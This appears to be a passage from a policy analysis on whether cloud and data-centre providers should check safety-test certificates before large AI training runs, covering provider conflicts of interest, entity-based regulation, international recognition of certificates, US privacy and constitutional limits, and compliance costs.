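On these figures, about half of the computing power was rented and half came from the developer's own corporate group. The split is approximate because DeepMind's figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million. The figures also cover all of a developer's work, including running finished models, which took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

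Nobody publishes a list of where each training run took place. Anthropic has called Amazon its primary training provider. xAI trained Grok 2 in 2024 on 20,000 H100s supplied by Oracle, then built its own site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A developer can therefore go from renting compute to owning it within about a year.

SpaceX has since become a large provider itself. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, although Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other company.

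Ownership is concentrated in a few American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all that manufacturers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

### Leased sites

Some arrangements fall between renting and owning. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres, but lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. At a site in Milam County, Texas, SoftBank's company SB Energy builds and owns the data centre, while OpenAI decides how to group and connect the chips. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s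 SB Energy* that OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SB Energy in August 2026.

Anthropic is moving in the same direction. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which other companies supply the land and electricity and run the data centres day to day, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it.

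The chips may have yet another owner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion.

It is hard to say who the compute provider is in a deal like that. The financing company owns the chips but probably employs nobody who could meter their use. The site operator can switch off the power, but the electricity meter may be its only evidence of what the chips did. A law would have to name one of them, or a developer could escape the duty by changing its contracts and go on training on the same chips. The site operator seems the better choice because it can stop a run, and the law could also make the chip owner write the testing requirement into its lease.

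### Providers with an interest in the result

A provider cannot act as a check on a developer when both are the same company, as with Google, Meta and SpaceX. Refusing service would mean stopping the company's own project, and the executives who would have to approve this decision already know whether the model has a certificate.

A cloud provider that has invested in a developer could also lose money on its shares if it holds up a model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, may invest up to $15 billion more, and owns roughly 9% of the company. Reports before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing valued it at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, which would make Amazon's stake worth between $135 billion and $180 billion. By comparison, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110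 billion with Amazon through 2036. If a hold on a new model cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose at least $13 billion on its shares, whatever happened to that spending.

Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and committed another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds and keep a fee, so a provider that blocked a release would lose fees as well. Those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

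A developer can also invest in its provider. OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy, the company building OpenAI's Texas site.

These ties would mostly make a provider lenient, but some of the same companies could gain from being harsh. Anthropic's filing describes the cloud companies as “investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors”. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes the filing's warning that the resulting conflicts of interest could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Google would lose money on its shares if it delayed an Anthropic training run, but its own models might gain customers. An outsider could not tell which motive was behind a decision.

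SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows how much discretion a provider may claim. Elon Musk said SpaceX reserved the right to take back the chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) notes that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. A legal duty should give a provider that competes with its customer much less discretion, for instance by allowing a hold only when a certificate is missing or mismatched.

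A provider may also depend too heavily on one customer. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, got about $900 million, or 45% of its revenue, from its largest customer and 20% from the next largest. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. The dependence is easing, as no customer accounted for more than 35% of CoreWeave's backlog of signed contracts at the end of 2025, down from 85% a year earlier, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Oracle may be more exposed. Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026) puts Oracle's contract with OpenAI at $300 billion over five years.

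Contract terms could reduce this pressure. Many of Anthropic's commitments require payment whether or not it uses the chips. If the law required developers to keep paying rent during a justified hold, the provider would not immediately lose money by imposing one, and the developer would have a strong reason to finish its tests on time. The provider might still worry about losing the next contract.

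Chip sellers can also have ties to the cloud providers they supply. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia owns close to 13% of CoreWeave. The November 2026 remote-access rule relies on chip sellers to look into the data centres they supply, so a seller may have to question a company it partly owns.

### Four remedies

Under Heim and colleagues' proposal to include compute supplied within a company, DeepMind would have to place an order with Google's data-centre staff, declare the training run and give a certificate number, as an outside customer would. Someone at Google would have to sign the order, and a prosecutor could use a false order as evidence. The rule would also stop Google from gaining an advantage over competitors that rent compute.

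But it isn't obvious which work belongs to the internal customer. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between a third and two thirds of Google's AI computing power in 2025, and the range is wide partly because it's unclear which work counts as DeepMind's. For example, Google counts most sales of its Gemini models to businesses as cloud business. If the duty applied to particular divisions, companies would have a reason to relabel work as another division's. It would be safer to require an order for any job above a certain size, whichever part of the group submitted it. Even then, there would be a record of the internal order but no independent person to act on it.

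If a provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer, a separate compliance unit might verify the testing. Banks already have compliance staff who can block a payment that the sales department wants to make. The provider's unit could have its own budget and a head whom the company could not dismiss without the regulator's consent. This could work for checking a certificate, which requires little judgement. It would work less well if the unit had to assess an ambiguous explanation for a late test, because its staff's careers would still depend on the group.

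The unit may be more useful for protecting rivals, because it could keep Anthropic's declarations and test dates from Google's own AI researchers. The engineers who run the machines would still see how many chips Anthropic was using, so any ban on sharing information with those researchers would have to cover the engineers too.

Outside auditors could compare the meter readings, the invoices and the public register. Most of this is ordinary accounting, so many more firms could do it than could evaluate a frontier model. However, an auditor who visits once a year may not find an uncertified run until long after the model has gone on sale. Audits are also much less useful when the same company is both provider and developer. If Tarn bills Larkfield for 40,000 chips, the auditor can check Tarn's invoice against Larkfield's payment, and the two companies have opposite interests in the amount.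 For a transfer between two divisions of Google, the auditor has no records from a second company with an opposing interest to check against.

The most promising remedy is for the provider's systems to report every large job directly and automatically to the regulator, which would order any hold itself. A provider that had invested in its customer, or depended on it, would no longer have to choose between obeying the law and keeping its own income. To protect the customer, it would have to falsify records and risk its staff being prosecuted to help another company.

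Direct reports are much weaker evidence when the provider is also the developer, because the same company measures the computing use and trains the model. The regulator would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the electricity supplier, the chip manufacturer or an employee. The usual chip sales records would be incomplete for Google, which gets about three quarters of its computing power from chips it designed itself.

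The law would also have to define an affiliated provider. Egan and Heim's identity check covers owners of at least a quarter of a company, so it would miss Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into about another 11% of Anthropic, although an agreement limits its stake to 12% unless Amazon waives the limit. A better test would use a threshold of perhaps 5% and count convertible notes, guarantees and unusually large contracts. It would probably classify most of the big providers as affiliated with at least one developer, so the law might as well require direct reporting for all of them.

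### The case for regulating developers directly

A government could leave providers out if so many of them are compromised. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should apply to large AI companies as a whole. It would cover any company that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

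The main objection is to the compute threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A legislature would also have to keep rewriting its definition of training as methods changed. A company's size and spending change more slowly than training methods, and politicians without a technical background can understand them.

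Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that testing a single model would not reveal. A developer might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if one can act on its own but knows little about biological weapons and the other is weak but has that knowledge. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one.

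Supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Under rules for companies, nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The developer would report at regular intervals on what it had found in all its models, and again before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

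This argument extends easily to compute providers. Tarn can see how many chips Larkfield is using, but not how it vets its staff or guards its algorithms. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. A regulator can identify them from news reports, demand their records and send in inspectors, much as embedded evaluators already work inside some of them. Developers get half of frontier computing power from their own corporate group, where a duty on the provider is in effect a duty on the developer. For most of the other half, the duty would give a competitor or a shareholder power over the developer's work.

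A company could try to escape the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking regulators, for instance, check whether two firms are under common control. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would also be easy to notice.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about developers behind the frontier. If dangerous abilities spread to many cheaper models, rules for the largest companies won't cover those models, and the two admit they have no very good answer.

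### What providers' records would add

A $1 billion spending threshold could miss some fairly large models. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip per hour, renting H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If failed runs and experiments quadrupled the computation, the bill would be about $560 million. A company with a small staff could therefore train a model above California's compute threshold and remain exempt. A lower spending threshold would miss fewer of these models, but it would also cover more companies that are not at the frontier.

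The regulator would also have to find out which developers had exceeded the limit, and providers' invoices are good evidence of what a developer spends. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on rented computing power and OpenAI $16.3 billion. A developer could not plausibly tell a regulator that it had spent $900 million on research if its providers had billed it for several times that. The invoices would also help the regulator link subsidiaries' spending to their corporate group, as long as each provider had established which group it was serving.

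Inspectors inside a developer depend on what the company shows them. If Larkfield told its inspectors about three training runs, but the records of its compute provider, Tarn, showed four, the inspectors would know to ask about the missing run.

The best reason to include providers is to find developers that regulators don't know about. Google has about 5 million H100 equivalents, around a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of roughly 20 million. The five developers in the table were using about 6 million. Much of the rest was used by other businesses, used to select social media posts and advertisements, or not yet installed. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s, less than 0.2% of the world total. A new company could rent that many before any regulator had heard of it, but the provider's sales staff would almost certainly know.

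A regulator may have no practical way to fine a foreign developer with no office, staff or bank account in the country, or to inspect its premises. If the developer rents chips from a domestic provider, the regulator can order that provider to ask for a certificate.

Providers need not be the main regulators of AI safety. Rules that apply directly to AI companies cover the known developers better, including what they do away from the chips. Providers' records help to check those developers' statements and to find developers nobody knew about. The records are most reliable when the provider has no stake in the customer, which is more likely if the customer is a newcomer than if it is Anthropic or OpenAI.

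### Training in another country

If one country imposed the duty, a developer could train in another, though a large developer would find it hard to leave quickly. Anthropic has said in its filing that moving its work to other providers would be “costly, time-consuming”, and it would still owe Amazon and Google the money it had promised them. A new company has no such commitments. A multinational provider could also offer a customer chips at a foreign site under an existing contract.

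Developers could try to avoid the duty by using data centres abroad, but the United States could largely prevent this on its own by applying the duty to American providers wherever their data centres are. The five companies that own 71% of the world's AI computing power are all American. Congress would have to pass the law, and host governments might object to American rules about customers in their countries. The law wouldn't require China's cooperation, but it also wouldn't cover Chinese providers.

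Other countries have less influence. If France or Japan imposed the duty alone, the duty would cover only data centres in that country, and a developer could train a model elsewhere and offer it there over the internet. These countries would do better to set conditions on access to their markets. The EU's duties already apply to models that developers sell in the EU, regardless of who trained them or where.

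The United States could extend the duty to foreign providers through chip export licences. A licence could require a data centre in Malaysia, for example, to ask for a test certificate before a large run and report any customer without one. The AI Diffusion Rule's standing authorisations might have suited such a condition, but they no longer exist. The US government would have to decide that it cared about safety testing in friendly countries as well as about Chinese access to chips, and it would need people to check the reports.

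Export conditions have the advantage of not needing China's agreement, but they would give China another reason to build its own chips. Huawei already makes AI chips, and a data centre that uses them needs no American licence. Chips a buyer already owns are also harder to control than new ones. A licence condition is therefore most effective while American chips are clearly better and foreign providers want to buy more of them.

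### Recognising one another's certificates

If countries adopted the verification duty separately, a developer could soon have to repeat the same tests for each of them. To avoid this, the countries might agree to recognise one another's certificates, so that a provider in Singapore could accept one from an American certifier.

Countries should find it easy to recognise each other's proof that a test took place, because a provider anywhere can check a certificate that contains the model's fingerprint and a valid signature. Recognising that the test was good requires confidence in the other country's certifiers. One lax country could undermine the rest because developers would take their models there, so a recognition agreement would need common minimum tests and a way to suspend a member. Countries probably can't recognise each other's judgements about whether a result is acceptable, since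 governments differ about how much risk they will tolerate. Each country could accept the test report and still make its own decision about release.

The thresholds would have to match too, since a model above the EU's may fall below California's.

Recognition would require the United States to set up the certifiers and public register it lacks, and to accept foreign tests of models sold to Americans. China would have to do the same and let its providers reject Chinese developers without a certificate. Getting American and Chinese officials to trust each other's certifiers would be harder, because both governments want their own companies to succeed and some of the tests concern weapons. A record signed by protected hardware would help only if both sides trusted the chip's manufacturer. Recognition therefore seems more likely to begin among allies.

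### An international agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as monitor compliance. It would first run evaluations and build on the network of national AI safety institutes. Governments would then agree on common safeguards at their AI summits, and the agency would begin to monitor compliance and try out audits and inspections of data centres.

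In this arrangement, the agency would judge national systems rather than individual models. Tarn would check Larkfield's certificate, its regulator would check Tarn, and the agency would check the regulator. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would penalise countries without an agency-certified system by barring them from importing advanced chips. To enforce the ban, governments would give each chip a unique identity, keep a registry, track changes of ownership and audit a random selection of chips.

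Belfield thinks chips suit this approach even better than nuclear materials. Each item on the main international list of nuclear-related exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies. The comparison is fair for the most advanced chips, but the approach favours the countries that already control those steps. Other countries would be accepting inspections partly to keep buying from a rival.

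Belfield assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models, and says his proposals would be much less appealing if that stopped or if distributed training improved a lot. He wrote in 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and presented the agency as an extension of national rules that were already taking shape. The United States would now first have to pass a domestic law for the agency to certify, and then let foreign inspectors into data centres belonging to companies such as Google and Amazon, some of which may also do government work.

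The United States would also have to change its chip policy. Under Belfield's proposal, the main incentive for joining is access to advanced chips. This would attract China only if the United States were willing to sell it chips once it met the agency's standards. Current US controls depend instead on where a company has its headquarters. If the United States refused to sell regardless of what China did, China would be accepting inspections for little in return.

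China would have to declare its large clusters, admit inspectors and put chips from its own manufacturers on the registry. If the registry omitted those chips, it would cover less of the country's computing power as Huawei and others produced more. The offer of imported chips becomes less valuable to China as its own chip industry improves, but its government might still agree if it feared an American accident or an uncontrolled race more than it disliked inspection.

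Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, as it did for nuclear energy. Governments could begin with the parts that are useful without China, such as a shared chip registry among allies and joint tests by their safety institutes. Those steps would make it harder to train an untested model at a data centre in an allied country. They would not cover a Chinese developer training on Chinese chips until China agreed to take part.

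## Customer confidentiality, constitutional limits and the cost of compliance

Regulators and inspectors can use only the information that compute providers may lawfully collect and hand over. Customers regard much of it as secret, and US statutes and the Constitution protect some of it.

### Four kinds of data

Tarn needs billing records to run its business, but it has no ordinary reason to look at Larkfield's model weights. Other useful data falls between these extremes.

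| Data | What it reveals | What contracts and technology allow | What privacy law adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and identity records | Who the customer is, how many chips it rents and for how long | The provider collects them to run the account | EU law protects the details of individual owners and staff; US law restricts disclosure to the government |
| Cluster statistics, such as power and network traffic | The size and timing of a run | Providers already monitor them for performance and security | Mostly not personal data; the US restriction probably applies |
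| Chip-level statistics | Utilisation, and perhaps the type of work | Providers often collect them, but may need the customer's agreement on machines it controls | The same |
| Code, training data and model weights | Almost everything | Providers promise to stay out, and the customer may hold the only key | The strongest protection, especially if the data describes individuals |

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) compares the terms of the three largest cloud companies. Amazon promises to use customers' content only with their consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and says it gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are less explicit and let it process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services. All three also sell confidential computing, which prevents even the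 provider from seeing customers' data.

These promises allow for legal demands, so a valid law could require Tarn to hand over data that it can read. Encryption is a firmer barrier, because a provider without the key can't read the data even if the law requires it to.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about individuals, so it covers the names and home addresses that Tarn collects in its identity check but has little bearing on the number of chips Larkfield rents. A provider may process such details to meet a legal duty only if the duty comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American rule would not be enough. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would have required providers to keep foreign customers' details for two years after an account closed. This conflicts with the GDPR's limits on keeping unused data, as the Center for Democracy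 & Technology argued in *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024). Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that many countries' privacy laws also cover IP addresses and employees' usernames.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a more direct obstacle in American law. It bars companies that offer computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process, with exceptions such as emergencies and the customer's consent. A subpoena is enough for names, addresses and payment details, but other records may require a court order. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, pointed out that the 2024 proposal would have required providers to disclose customer records without legal process. The Center for Democracy & Technology agreed, arguing that the general emergency powers behind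 the proposal couldn't override a specific statute.

The same problem would affect automatic reports to a regulator, which are otherwise the best remedy when providers have a stake in their customers. Congress could solve it by writing an exception into the law that creates the duty, but a state legislature or federal agency could not. Larkfield could also consent to disclosure when it files its notice. The act covers services offered to the public, so it probably wouldn't restrict Google's reports about its own AI division.

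### When a provider's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read private files. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches for its own reasons. Lu asks when a monitoring law would turn a compute provider into an agent of the government.

The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company that searches its customers' files is acting as a government agent, and the federal appeals courts have developed several. Some courts consider whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or itself. Others consider whether the government compelled the search. Many of the recent cases concern child sexual abuse material. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when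 it compared the hashes of customers' files with those of known images. The law required Google to report such material if it found any, but did not require it to look. In another case, Facebook's statement that it had a business reason for monitoring its platform was enough to show that it was not a government agent.

It is therefore fairly safe constitutionally to make providers report what they already know, but not to make them search. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents, because it covered only training runs they knew about. If a new law forced providers to inspect training data, which none of the three companies is publicly known to do, they could hardly claim to be doing it for their own purposes.

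Even when a company searches voluntarily, officials may not look further than it did without a warrant. Two appeals courts found that officials exceeded the company's search by viewing files that software had flagged but no employee had opened, and two others found that they did not. If Tarn's classifier flagged a workload and nobody at Tarn examined it, a regulator might need a warrant to inspect the customer's files.

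### Records that a third party holds

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court let police obtain the numbers a suspect had dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu concludes that records of how much compute a customer bought and used will probably be unprotected for the same reason.

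Lu expects courts to treat encrypted content differently. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected mobile phone location records even though telephone companies held them, partly because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. Lu argues that cloud computing is becoming similarly hard to avoid, and that customers who encrypt their data have also taken steps to hide it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption creates no such protection because it resembles writing in a foreign language, which the government may translate. Lu replies that nobody can guess a modern encryption key the way a translator can learn a language. Courts have not settled the question.

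The comparison with mobile phones seems weaker for Larkfield than for an ordinary user, because a company that negotiates a contract for 40,000 chips chooses its provider deliberately and could buy its own hardware. Larkfield's best argument is the encryption.

A provider might also try to get the customer's consent through its terms of service. Courts are divided on whether this works. One held in 2020 that a Microsoft user had agreed to a scan of his files by accepting the terms. Another held in 2010 that email users kept their privacy rights even though the provider's terms let it access their accounts. A clause that Larkfield's lawyers had negotiated would be better evidence of consent than terms that somebody accepted without reading. But if the law barred every provider from serving Larkfield without that clause, Larkfield could argue that its consent wasn't voluntary.

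### Forced decryption as forced speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply a lenient test to commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu expects a requirement to report when a training run took place and how much compute it used to pass easily. If a provider had to report whether a model could help with cyberattacks, it would be giving an opinion, and courts might demand a stronger justification.

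Lu's most ambitious argument is that a law forcing a cloud company to write a back door into its encryption would compel speech. She argues that the company's encryption code expresses its public commitment to privacy, so the law would make it contradict itself. Apple also objected to compelled speech in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order for it to write software that would bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts resolved the dispute. If Lu is right, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly targeted method. A back door into every customer's data would be too broad, since only a few customers might be training a dangerous model.

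This conclusion is less secure than her others. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and both of the encryption software decisions she relies on involved academic work. One of those courts later withdrew its opinion. Banks also promise their customers confidentiality, but the law still requires them to build systems for reporting those customers.

The table applies her reasoning to the forms that a duty on Tarn could take.

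| What Tarn must do | Risk of an unlawful search | Risk of compelled speech |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a certificate in a register | None, because Tarn examines no customer data | None |
| Report the customer, chips and dates | Low, because these are ordinary business records | Low, because the report is factual |
| Meter the run with readings it already collects | Low | Low |
| Install new monitors and classify the work | Moderate, because the law compels the search | Low for readings, higher if Tarn must judge the customer's purpose |
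| Judge whether a test was good or a model is dangerous | High if Tarn has to read the customer's data | High, because the judgement is an opinion |
| Decrypt code or weights | High | High if Tarn has to write the software |

Looking up a certificate or checking a signed record from a trusted execution environment raises neither problem. Withholding chips is neither a search nor speech, so a developer would have to challenge it on other grounds, such as unfair procedure.

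### Objections from industry and civil-liberties groups

Nearly every kind of organisation affected by the 2024 proposal criticised it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized firms, including hosting companies and data centres, argued that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to include blogging platforms. The coalition also predicted that providers would check every customer, including Americans, because they couldn't otherwise tell who was foreign. Microsoft asked the Commerce Department to remove “burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements”, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024).

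Several groups doubted that the checks would work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition and Voci both cited a presidential advisory committee, which had concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. Hackers can use stolen accounts, and the committee warned that the checks might increase demand for them. This is a good objection to a rule against hacking, but it is much less relevant to training, because a provider's sales team would notice if someone used a stolen account to rent 40,000 chips for months.

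On AI, the coalition said providers cannot monitor what customers run and so can't know when one is training a model. That is overstated for large clusters, because providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect usage data. But the coalition was right that most hosting companies don't employ people who could judge a model's capabilities. It asked the department to let providers rely on customers' own declarations. SIIA (2024), a software industry association writing with several others, wanted the department to consider the AI reports in a separate rule.

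Civil-liberties groups focused on the customer data that providers would hold. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warned that large stores of personal information would attract both hackers and government demands. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommended that providers destroy copies of American customers' identity documents soon after checking them, and that they keep less information about foreign customers and delete it sooner.

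The comment period for the November 2026 remote-access rule is still open, and no trade association or civil-liberties group appears to have published a comment yet. Their objections may resemble those made to earlier proposals. In 2024 the Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that cloud resellers would have to show their closely guarded customer lists to their suppliers. The new rule extends such questions to the customers' customers. Foreign governments are also asking for more information. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

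### What compliance would cost

In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that its proposal would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. It expected an identity check and a report on a training run to take an average of 20 minutes each.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the department's estimate of 20 minutes, or about $39, was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey of global banks in which one customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took between 31 and 210 days. The survey's publisher, Fenergo, sells software for these checks, so it has an interest in showing that they are expensive. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set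 up an identification programme.

These amounts are small compared with the cost of a large training run. At $2 per chip per hour, Larkfield's whole order would cost about $230 million.

| Item | Cost | Share of Larkfield's rent |
|---|---|---|
| One identity check, on the department's estimate | $39 | Less than 0.0001% |
| One review at the top of the banks' range | $4,500 | 0.002% |
| Setting up a programme at a smaller provider | $1 million | 0.4% |
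| One day with the chips idle | $1.9 million | 0.8% |

Delay would cost Larkfield far more than the paperwork. If the chips stood idle for 31 days, as long as the quickest bank reviews took, the company would lose about $60 million in rent. That is a good reason to finish the identity check before the rental period begins.

None of these estimates includes the cost of the safety tests, the certifier's fees or the work of investigating a mismatch. They also come from a proposal that covered ordinary cloud accounts, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of metering a frontier run.

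### Small providers

An identification programme costs a small provider nearly as much as it costs a large one. A company renting out 100 chips at $2 an hour each earns at most $1.75 million a year, and a $1 million programme would take more than half of that. A company with 13,000 H100s, about the minimum for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at peak speed, could earn about $228 million a year at the same price, and the programme would take 0.4% of that.

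A high threshold is therefore the obvious safeguard. Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because the rules would cover only providers able to host workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In 2024 the Commerce Department refused to exempt small companies, arguing that attackers could use them to reach the wider network. That argument makes sense for hacking, which may take only one rented server, but not for training runs that need thousands of chips.

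Customers could also split their runs to stay below a threshold, as bank customers split their deposits to avoid reporting, so small providers could not be exempt from every requirement. But the regulator could ask them only for records they already keep for billing.

Small providers could also share the cost of compliance through an industry consortium. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have exempted companies from the identity checks if they ran an approved programme for detecting abuse. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the department would have looked favourably on members of a consortium that made its tools available to smaller companies. IST, a security think tank, began studying how such a consortium might work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that qualifying for the exemption would be more work than doing the checks. The idea remains untested because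 the department never finished the rule.

### Providers that compete with their customers

A provider with its own AI division could learn a lot from a rival's compliance file. Larkfield's declaration would reveal the size and dates of its next run, the confirmations would show whether testing was on schedule, and chip counters would show how efficiently Larkfield was using the hardware. The provider can already see some of this, but the duty would add to it and put it all in one place.

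Collecting less information is the best way to protect customers' confidentiality. Hash matching in the abuse-material cases shows that a provider can run a narrow check without its staff reading customers' files. In *Miller*, the court accepted a finding that Google's system was reliable. Comparing a model's fingerprint with the one on its certificate would be a similarly narrow check. But hash matching works because it looks for known files, so it offers no precedent for judging an unfamiliar model.

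The law could also forbid providers to use compliance data for any other purpose and penalize misuse. Such a ban would be hard to enforce. If a provider moved up its own product launch after seeing a rival's schedule, the rival might suspect misuse but would struggle to prove it. Requiring providers to delete the data early would be more dependable, although they would have to keep some records long enough for the regulator to audit them.

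### Wrongful refusal

Penalties for missed violations encourage providers to turn customers away, and the 2024 proposal could have strengthened that incentive. The Global Network Initiative warned that individual senior managers might be liable for some failures. The Commerce Secretary could also have ordered providers to cut off a foreign customer or a whole country. Gilbert + Tobin notes that the Secretary would first have had to consider the competitive harm to American providers.

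Letting providers rely on other people's statements would reduce the pressure to refuse. American television distributors may already rely on programme makers' certificates about captions, unless they know or should know that a certificate is false. This rule is a useful precedent, though the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which cited it as a model, offered no evidence of how often the certificates are accurate. Tarn would rely on an independent certifier, which should be safer than taking Larkfield's word.

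Mistakes would still happen, so developers would need someone independent to review decisions. Voci asked for written reasons and an appeal when the department rejected a company's abuse-detection programme, and wanted the identity checks suspended until the appeal was over. Suspending a hold during an appeal would be risky, because Larkfield could finish its run in that time. In the abuse-material cases, judges did examine what providers and officials had done, but only during or after a criminal prosecution. A court working at that pace would be too slow to help a developer with idle chips, so the regulator would have to do the first review.
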